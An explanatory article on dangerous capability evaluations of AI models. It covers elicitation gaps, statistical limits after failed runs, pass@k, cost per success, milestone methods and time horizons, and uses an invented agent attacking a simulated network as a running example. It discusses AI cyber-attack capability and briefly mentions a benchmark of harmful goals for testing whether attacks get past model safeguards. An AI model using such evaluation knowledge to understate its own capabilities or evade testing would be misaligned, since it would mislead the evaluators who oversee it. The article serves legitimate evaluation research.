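# Elicitation gaps and success rates in dangerous capability evaluations of AI

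## Dangerous capability tests and what a low score leaves open

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research on its own. Most of these evaluations test large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply. These models can also write commands that a computer runs, so many evaluators now give them a working computer system and a goal rather than the list of questions they once used.

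AI companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and outside organisations test them too. METR, a research non-profit, designs tests of whether models can carry out long tasks without supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies risks including misuse in cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several methods: question sets graded by software, tasks on a live computer system, sessions in which domain experts probe a model, and studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI does not present its results as certifying that a model is safe, because it considers the science too new.

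Unlike ordinary benchmarks, METR's dangerous capability tests start from a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to harm. Beth Barnes explained in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, that METR works backwards from the threat model to tasks. While a benchmark is usually just a data set, METR's tests are closer to a protocol, with rules for running the tasks and for judging how much assurance a result provides.

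### The parts of a test

In an invented example, an AI agent must break into a small simulated company network and find a flag, a short string of text stored on a database server. AISI uses such capture-the-flag tasks extensively, partly because a program can score them by checking whether the agent found the flag.

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the program that gives the model prompts, tools and memory. Here, it passes the model's commands to the network and returns whatever the network sends back. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way and run in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

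Each run has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the invented agent may use 2 million of them. Evaluators set this limit differently. METR's example protocol of March 2024 recommends a budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour for the task, while AISI has run some of its network simulations with 100 million tokens.

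A run scores one if the agent submits the flag and zero if it does not. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, on one task or averaged over a set of tasks. This rate is then compared with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. Suppose the invented model's developer has promised stronger protection against theft and misuse if the agent succeeds in half its runs on a set of similar tasks. Real thresholds often include an early warning. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has "alert thresholds" meant to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment.

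### One failed run and three explanations

The invented agent starts on an office computer. It scans the network, finds a web server with outdated software and takes control of it through a known flaw. A settings file on the web server contains the database password. The agent tries three times to connect to the database from the office computer and gets no response. It then ends the run with a message that the database appears to be offline. It has used 600,000 of its 2 million tokens, and it scores zero. The intended solution was to connect from the web server, because the database accepts connections only from that machine.

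A model may fail a test by chance. Language models normally pick each token with some randomness, so the same agent with the same instructions can take a different path on each run. METR found that results can vary widely between runs of identical agents, even at the setting meant to remove most of the randomness. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of AI attacks on simulated networks, also reports high variance between runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the simulation only once would have a 70% chance of recording a failure.

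The failure may also come from the test set-up. The database may really have crashed. Or the scaffold may never have shown the agent its remaining budget, and the model, trained as a chat assistant, may have reported a problem and waited for help as if a user were present. METR (2024) calls a failure spurious if it has an easy general fix and reveals little about capability, such as a formatting error or a software bug. Its examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds that a little further training would remove, and an agent that stops trying with plenty of budget left. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, and it includes finding and removing such obstacles.

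A model can fail a task because its budget is too small, even when the test has no bugs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare giving a model a modest budget and a single answer to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in one test suite under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what the models can do.

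The remaining explanation is that the model lacks the ability. It may not understand that a server can accept connections from one machine and ignore another, or it may understand this in the abstract but fail to apply it in the middle of a long task. In either case, repeated runs and a better scaffold would not help. The explanations can also combine. A poor scaffold may lower the success rate without reducing it to zero, so that which runs succeed depends on luck.

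### Telling the explanations apart

The single zero is consistent with all of these explanations, so the evaluator needs more observations. To check for chance, the evaluator can repeat the run unchanged. If the model finds the flag in two of the next ten runs, it can do the task and the first failure was due to chance. If it fails all ten, it may still have a low success rate, and the upper limit on that rate depends on the number of runs.

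Someone has to read the log to find a fault in the set-up, and METR's protocol calls for this on every run that scores below the maximum. For the invented agent, the reader would first check that the database was online and that a human tester could still reach it by the intended route. The evaluator might then add a line to the prompt containing the remaining budget and an instruction to check conclusions before stopping. This line gives the agent no information specific to the network, so a success after the change would show that the original set-up had hidden an ability the model already had. METR also treats a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation.

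Evaluators can't test for inability directly, but it becomes the likelier explanation when the agent keeps failing at the same point after they have repeated the runs, repaired the scaffold and raised the budget. Splitting the task can then locate the weakness. If the agent captures the flag once it is told that the database accepts connections only from the web server, it could carry out the attack but had not diagnosed the obstacle. METR would still count the original failure as real, since no single piece of advice in a prompt could supply the missing hint for every task. An experienced attacker could get past this limitation by giving the agent the hint, but a novice probably could not.

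Even a thorough search for fixes leaves doubt about whether a model has reached its limit. METR calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix, but acknowledges that the cause may be a missing tool that would take a lot of work to build. It also describes its categories as reasoned guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that when more computation brings no improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may be using the computation badly.

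AISI's second network simulation, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the first round of tests. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not establish that the earlier checkpoint could have done so, since the model itself had changed, but it does show that a correct report of failure may not stay useful for long.

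### Why a success outweighs a failure

Suppose the invented agent captures the flag on its fourth run. That one success proves the model can do this task with this scaffold, budget and network, even if later runs fail. This holds only if the agent actually carried out the attack, without a scoring error or a solution memorised in training. The success also doesn't show what the model can do under other conditions. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

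Failing a dangerous capability test supports a much weaker conclusion than passing one, because the test conditions may have caused the failure. The difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation is called the elicitation gap. This gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Evaluators therefore usually read a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Establishing a ceiling, which is a justified upper bound on what the model could do under stated conditions, requires a separate argument. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out, in which case the final score is only a lower bound.

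Researchers disagree about how much a low score shows when testers have tried hard to elicit a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability and that no improvement within the current paradigm will change this. METR is more hopeful. If a developer's team spends a month on elicitation and finds no large gains, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a large effort. It adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress in building agents may later make the gains easy to achieve. The two views are partly compatible, since METR makes a probabilistic claim about a limited period and does not offer the guarantee that Barnett and Thiergart rule out.

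Published evaluations often fall short of either standard. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied statistical tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the model was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration.

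### What depends on a low score

A low score in a dangerous capability evaluation benefits the developer. It can support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and save the developer the cost of added safeguards. In an ordinary product benchmark, by contrast, a score that is too low mostly hurts the seller, who therefore has good reason to find the fault and publish a higher score.

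A model can score low without anyone cheating. METR points out that a model trained as a helpful assistant is usually poorly equipped for long independent tasks and will do badly unless someone makes an effort to prepare it. A low score can also end the inquiry. AISI's pilot scheme began with quick automated tests and moved on to more intensive ones if the first results looked concerning, so it might never have tested further for a capability that the quick tests missed. AISI listed such false negatives as an open problem.

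Later users may also try harder than the evaluator did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the evaluator as a stand-in for an untrusted user, which works only if the evaluator is at least as dangerous as that user. A small team with a few weeks may not match thousands of users who experiment for months. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, can also train it further. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer who cannot bound what others will elicit has a rational reason to restrict access. It also asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions.

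### When a test overstates capability

Errors can also make a score too high. A bug in the scoring may reward a wrong answer, or the model may have seen the solution in training. Elicitation can inflate a score if evaluators improve the agent on the same tasks they later use to test it, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks. Evaluators can also overestimate a model by blaming the set-up for the model's real failures, and METR accepts that this can happen with its own procedure.

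Developers could abuse this correction by dismissing unwelcome successes as flukes. METR therefore recommends altering and re-running a task only if the task or agent code has a clear bug, or if a new human trial shows that the task has become significantly easier.

Overstating a model's capabilities can waste money, delay useful products and direct attention to the wrong risk. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a dispute about whether this happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. The benchmark comparison bears on whether Mythos was exceptional, but the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about capability because it also depends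 on who had access and what they tried to do.

To account for both errors, METR's protocol recommends very cautious thresholds for a first evaluation. When a model crosses one, the protocol recommends pausing to build better tests before adopting expensive protections against a risk that may not exist. METR acknowledges that a developer under pressure to release could design the new tests to produce the result it wants.

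## What failed runs say about a task's success rate

Evaluators estimate an agent's success rate from a limited number of runs. If every run fails, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Even a rate that looks negligible in a test can matter to an attacker who tries hundreds of times.

### The upper limit after zero successes

Suppose an agent fails to capture the flag in all ten runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 50% success rate would fail all ten runs only about 0.1% of the time, so ten failures make that rate hard to believe. They do not rule out a 10% success rate, because an agent with that rate would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time.

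By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the rate that would give the observed failures only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
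| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If every run fails, the upper limit on the success rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, provided there are more than about 30. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs, so an evaluator who wants a limit of 0.1% needs almost 3,000 failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces such limits back to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

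The 95% describes how often the method works. An evaluator who applied it to many tasks would set the limit too low on at most 5% of them. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent's success rate is below 26%, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

The formula also assumes independent runs under the same conditions. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, all ten runs fail for the same reason, and another hundred would fail too. The limit then applies only to the agent with the bug. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance but cannot close an elicitation gap.

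A few successes also leave a wide range of possible success rates. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's corporate network simulation, which is consistent with any success rate from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level.

### The chance of at least one success

The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. Since k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k,

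pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. A short test would probably miss that the agent can do the task, because it fails all of ten runs 82% of the time, as the table shows.

Seeing no successes in a test gives little reassurance about an attacker who makes the same number of attempts. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 3.0%, and an agent with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 100 attempts (pass@100). To be 95% confident from testing alone that pass@100 is below 50%, an evaluator would need about 430 runs without a success. For pass@100 below 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800.

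When some runs succeed, evaluators can estimate pass@k by imagining that they draw k of their n recorded runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If c of the runs succeeded, C(n − c, k) of those draws contain only failures. The share of draws with at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, 35 of the 120 possible draws of 3 runs contain only failures, so the estimate is 71%. Putting the observed rate of 30% into the formula for pass@k would give 66%. The draw-based estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true pass@k, while the simpler calculation is too low on average. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, credit the unbiased estimator to the 2021 paper that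 introduced the HumanEval coding benchmark. The estimator works only if k is no larger than n. If no run succeeded, it gives zero for every k, and the upper limit is more informative.

### What an average success rate hides

Evaluators often report one success rate for a whole set of tasks. A mean of 2% over 100 tasks can describe very different agents:

| How the agent performs on the 100 tasks | Mean success rate | Tasks solved within 10 attempts each | Tasks solved within 100 attempts each |
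|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 2 and never solves the other 98 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Solves 10 of them 20% of the time and never solves the other 90 | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Solves every task 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |

Retrying doesn't help the first agent, which solves a task on the first attempt or never. With enough retries, the third agent will solve nearly every task. A reader who knows only the mean cannot tell which agent the evaluators tested, and neither can the evaluators if they ran each task once. Running every task a second time would help, because the first agent would solve the same two tasks again, while the third would almost certainly solve different ones, if it solved any.

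The mean also doesn't show which tasks the agent solved. Two tasks that it solves reliably may be the easiest in the set or the two that matter most for an attack. Reporting the number of runs and successes for each task shows both which tasks the agent solved and how reliably it solved them.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Evaluators often want pass@k for far more attempts than they can run. A common shortcut is to calculate pass@k for small k, fit a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes), and extend the line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues found several faults in this approach. The fitted points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The power law may also hold only at large k, or not at all. In their tests, the extended lines sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

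Their own method estimates how success rates vary across tasks. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a curve over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. It finds the parameters that make the observed successes and failures most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. With α = 1 and β = 49, for example, the mean success rate is 2% and pass@100 is 67%, between the extremes in the table above. A task with no successes still contributes, because the results on the other tasks indicate how common very low rates are.

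The method also changes which tasks get the most runs. Once a task has a few successes, its chance of being solved in 1,000 attempts is close to 100%, and further runs add little. The next run therefore goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, or if several are tied, to the one of those with the fewest attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the predictions on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from a coding competition set, a mathematics set and AdvBench, a set of harmful goals for testing whether attacks can get past a model's safeguards. They made predictions from a small part of the data and compared them with the full results, for up to 1,000 attempts per problem. Across the models and data sets, their predictions were the closest to the true values, with less than a tenth of the squared error of other methods in some cases.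 An earlier method, which also fitted a distribution, consistently underestimated the values for large k. The researchers could not easily separate the benefit of choosing tasks this way from the benefit of the better fit.

These predictions assume that each attempt starts afresh with a fixed chance of success, which excludes an agent that reads its error messages and corrects its next attempt, as well as an attacker who adapts to each refusal. If the tasks' true success rates do not follow a beta distribution, the predictions can stay wrong however much data the evaluator collects. Impossible tasks are a particular problem because a beta distribution gives every task some chance of success. In a simulation where half the tasks had a 30% success rate and the other half could never be solved, spreading the runs evenly across tasks gave predictions that were too high. With few failures per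 task, the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones.

With 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers also could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000. They note that AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Their problems were much shorter than a simulated network attack, so the results may not apply to long agent tasks.

### When an attacker can try again

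A high pass@100 indicates a threat only if the attacker can make 100 attempts and recognise the one that worked. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, which runs cyber challenges for AI models, argues that many cyber attacks meet these conditions. It describes attackers with limited resources who target many systems at once and need only an occasional success. A failed attempt may leave the target unchanged and the same route open. Defenders also have to pick out real attacks from a large amount of harmless traffic, and they often struggle to prove who was responsible.

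Other attackers get only one chance. If a state-backed group fails against a particular live system, it may alert the defenders, who may then close the route for good. The group may also face political or legal consequences. Irregular accepts that the probability of success within very few attempts can matter more than cost in such cases. An agent with a 2% success rate has a 2% chance of succeeding in a single irreversible attempt, regardless of its pass@100.

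Success is easy to recognise in a capture-the-flag task but can be much harder to recognise elsewhere. Someone who asks a model 100 times for a laboratory procedure may receive two correct answers and 98 faulty ones, and testing each answer could take weeks. In that case, pass@100 overstates the practical danger unless the person has a quick way to check the answers.

The chance of at least one success also depends on what differs between attempts. Suppose an agent can break into any network with a particular outdated server but no others, and 2% of networks have one. A hundred attempts on a single randomly chosen network then have only a 2% chance of producing a success, because retrying doesn't change whether the network has the server. One attempt on each of a hundred randomly chosen networks has an 87% chance of producing at least one. The average success rate per attempt is 2% in both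 cases, so evaluators also need to know whether an attacker would retry one target or move on to others.

### The expected cost of a success

Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success for attackers who can retry. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If a run costs $10 and 2% of runs succeed, a success costs $500 on average, but the cost varies between attackers. About half would succeed within 35 runs, or $350, while one in twenty would still not have succeeded after spending nearly $1,500.

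In one of Irregular's own challenges, a leading model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which required exploiting a known flaw and moving through a network, the model succeeded in about 4.2% of runs, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Successful runs on the harder challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat challenges with costs this low as practically solved.

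This measure can show changes that a success rate doesn't. If a new model succeeds as often as an older one at a hundredth of the price, an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. Some developers have started to publish similar figures. According to Irregular, OpenAI's updated system card for GPT-5.2, which describes the model's tests, gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. The measure can also help evaluators choose how much computation to allow in a test.

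When no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The upper limit on the success rate also gives a lower limit on the cost per success. Ten failures at $10 each are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so a success might cost as little as $39. After 100 such failures, the lowest plausible cost is about $340. This minimum is roughly a third of the total spent.

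Irregular also suggests that zero successes probably mark a capability boundary, and that a rise from 0% to 1% is therefore significant. This is doubtful with typical numbers of runs. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 runs, so two identical agents could easily score 0% and 1%.

Irregular acknowledges several other weaknesses. Prices fall, so it recommends reporting token counts as well as dollars. A skilled attacker may build better tools and pay less per success than the evaluator, while an unskilled one may pay more because they can't reproduce the test set-up. Active defences on live systems can also raise the cost.

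### Milestones

Some success rates are too low to observe directly. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 runs and each run takes hours, an evaluator may never see a success. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for addressing this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Newer models have long since overtaken the Gemini 1.0 models they tested, but researchers have continued to examine the methods.

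The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step, with the earlier ones already completed, and measures how often it completes that step. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate for the whole task. Suppose the invented agent takes over the web server in 50% of attempts. When it starts with control of the server, it finds the database password in 40% of attempts. When it starts with the password, it works out in 10% of attempts that it must connect from the web server. When it starts already connected, it captures the flag in 50% of attempts. The estimate for the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%.

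This gives a more precise estimate than complete runs do. In 100 complete runs, an agent with a 1% success rate would probably succeed zero, one or two times. With 100 attempts at each step, the evaluator can expect about ten successes even at the hardest step. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, showed that milestones reduce the variance of the estimate, meaning how much it would differ from one test to the next. With N complete runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. With N attempts at each step, it is approximately

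(p²/N) × the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over the steps

where pᵢ is the success rate at step i. In the example, the typical error falls from 1 percentage point to less than 0.4.

With milestones, evaluators can also draw a strong claim from a few failures. On one of Phuong and colleagues' four-step tasks, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every step. The researchers reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in one run, at the 97.5% level. Ten failed runs of a complete task would give a limit of 31% at the same level. The reported limit is lower because it combines forty failures and assumes that an agent could complete the task only by passing all four steps in order.

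### Counting the help an expert gives

If an agent cannot complete a step at all, the expert best-of-N method measures how much human help it needs. Each time the agent has to act, the model produces N possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the task ends.

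The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Choosing the continuation in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The first position counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. The estimated success rate is the product of these probabilities over all the steps. If the expert chooses the first continuation three times and the third continuation once, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 1%.

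The method can reach solutions that would almost never appear in ordinary runs, and it works on tasks without clear milestones. But it takes a lot of expert time, because someone has to review the options at every step.

### How accurate the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with actual success rates on ten tasks in programming, logic and mathematics. They mostly used GPT-4o, with the older GPT-3.5 for some tasks, and ran each complete task 100 times. For the milestone method, they made 100 attempts at each step, each starting from one of the agent's own successful solutions to the previous step. For expert best-of-N, they did three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step.

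When the researchers counted a complete run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the right order, the actual success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When they counted any complete run with a correct final answer as successful, as most users would, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven of them.

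| Task | Actual success rate, judged by the final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Solving puzzles to find the next file | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modifying and running a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone method underestimates the success rate because it counts only one route to the answer. An agent may complete the steps in a different order, skip one or find another solution. The researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, so they expect a larger error on more realistic tasks. For example, a programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them.

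Expert best-of-N did worse on nine of the ten tasks, and its estimates bore little relation to the actual rates. The number-doubling task, which has eight steps, shows why. The agent nearly always completed all eight, but the method never assigns a step a probability above 1/2, even if every continuation on the list would work. Eight steps at 1/2 each give 0.4%, which matches the estimate in the table.

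No formula for converting bits into probabilities can fix this, because the same number of bits can correspond to very different success rates. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, adds at least one bit but barely changes the true success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task will have as many bits as a hard one.

Højmark and colleagues could check the methods only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeded, with actual success rates between 3% and 96%. The methods are most useful for much lower rates, where nobody knows the true rate to compare the estimates with.

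### When failure at one step does not end the attack

A milestone estimate usually describes one complete run, but an attacker who makes many attempts may keep the progress from earlier ones, which can greatly change the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare an attack that returns to the start after every failure with one that keeps each completed step. In the network example, the first happens if the defenders remove the agent after every mistake, and the second if the agent keeps control of the web server while it works on the database.

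Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% success rate, and the attacker can make 100 attempts, each at a single step. If every failure returns the attacker to the start, the attack requires four successes in a row, and the chance of that within 100 attempts is less than 1%. If the attacker keeps each completed step, any four successes are enough, and the chance rises to 99%.

The researchers applied their model to the four-step Gemini task with ten failures at each step. They calculated how many tries an attacker could make with the results still supporting, at 97.5% confidence, a chance of completion of 1% or less. The limit was 185 tries if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent kept its progress. The forty failures therefore support a useful claim about attacks that must restart after each failure, but almost none about attacks that can continue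 from where they failed.

Both figures assume that the agent has no alternative route and that its success rates in deployment are no higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. Evaluators cannot check either assumption from the test alone. A hidden factor that affects every step would violate the second. For example, if two steps each succeed 2% of the time independently, the chance of passing both on the first try is 0.04%, but if both succeed whenever the target is badly configured, and 2% of targets are, the chance is 2%.

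### Making rare events more common

Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators use established mathematics for rare events. One of its main tools is importance sampling, which makes a rare event more frequent and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model would produce a particular sequence of text once in ten million runs, and an altered version produces it once in a hundred. The evaluator counts each appearance in the altered version's runs as 1/100,000 of an event. The average over many runs then gives the original model's probability of producing the sequence.

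Expert best-of-N resembles importance sampling, since the expert makes success more frequent and the formula is meant to correct for this. But the formula's correction depends only on a continuation's position in the list, while importance sampling compares the text's actual probabilities under the two versions of the model.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the altered version by adjusting the model's weights until the rare event becomes more frequent. The main difficulty is that an event can usually happen in many ways. If the altered model concentrates on one of them, the others may never appear, and the estimate will be too low. Or one of the others may appear by chance with a very large correction and make the estimate much too high. The method therefore limits how far the altered model moves from the original and checks whether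 a few samples dominate the result.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events that had reliable reference values, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In one group of tests on events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even after they accounted for adjusting the model. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples each typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not 1% from 5%.

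These results come from GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), which are tiny by current standards. Yang and colleagues used small models because checking the accuracy of the estimates required so much sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts could not use it. It also needs a signal of whether the model is getting closer to the event, which may be hard to define for a long network attack.

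## Success rates across task difficulty and model generations

Successive models can get steadily better at a long task even if they all still fail it. To detect this progress, evaluators compare success rates across tasks of different difficulty and several generations of models. They can also use these results to judge how much weight to give a single failure.

### How small errors add up

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and an agent completes each step with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability r^20.

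| Reliability at each step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 80% | 1% | 89% |
| 90% | 12% | 27% |
| 95% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 82% | almost zero |

If five successive models had these reliabilities and an evaluator ran each one ten times, they would succeed roughly 0, 0, 1, 4 and 8 times. The ability would seem to appear suddenly in the third model, although reliability rose with every generation. The improvement from 70% to 80% multiplied the success rate on the whole task by 14, but it would almost certainly not show up in ten runs.

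This calculation treats every error as final. If an agent with 80% reliability notices each failed step and gets one more try at it, its reliability per step rises to 96% and its success rate on the task from 1% to 44%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found signs of this kind of improvement in a sample of failed runs. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failed runs. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16, and its failures came on harder tasks.

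The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent may have a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, much as radioactivity halves over time. An agent that completes half of all 4-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 8-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks.

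### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" in language models as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near zero or chance through several model sizes and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, testing today's model would give no warning that the next one would have them.

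In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Many benchmarks gave credit only if the whole answer was correct. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum improves gradually, its share of perfect answers follows the same steep curve as the 20-step task. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden rise became gradual. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy had been above zero all along.

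In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues kept the strict scoring but had each model try again until it succeeded, which let them measure very low success rates. Small models that had seemed to score zero improved predictably with size. The researchers used that pattern to predict a larger model's coding score before training it, and came very close. They also found a task on which performance improved faster than the usual pattern, even with the better measurement.

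Later research supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that, even with gradual scoring, models stayed at chance on some tasks until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The same year, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer. Repeated scores of zero can therefore hide steady progress, but evaluators can't assume that they always do.

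### How METR measures a time horizon

METR deals with the problem by testing each model on tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from seconds to many hours, so that most models solve some and fail others. It uses this human completion time as the measure of difficulty.

The original study by Kwa and colleagues had 170 tasks. For example, identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics processors takes 8 hours. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

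A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. David Rein, a co-author of the study, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that this kind of average keeps people who take far longer than others from dominating the result. He accepted that failed attempts also carry information about difficulty, but said METR would need more people per task to use it well. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that such estimates supply the length of 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite.

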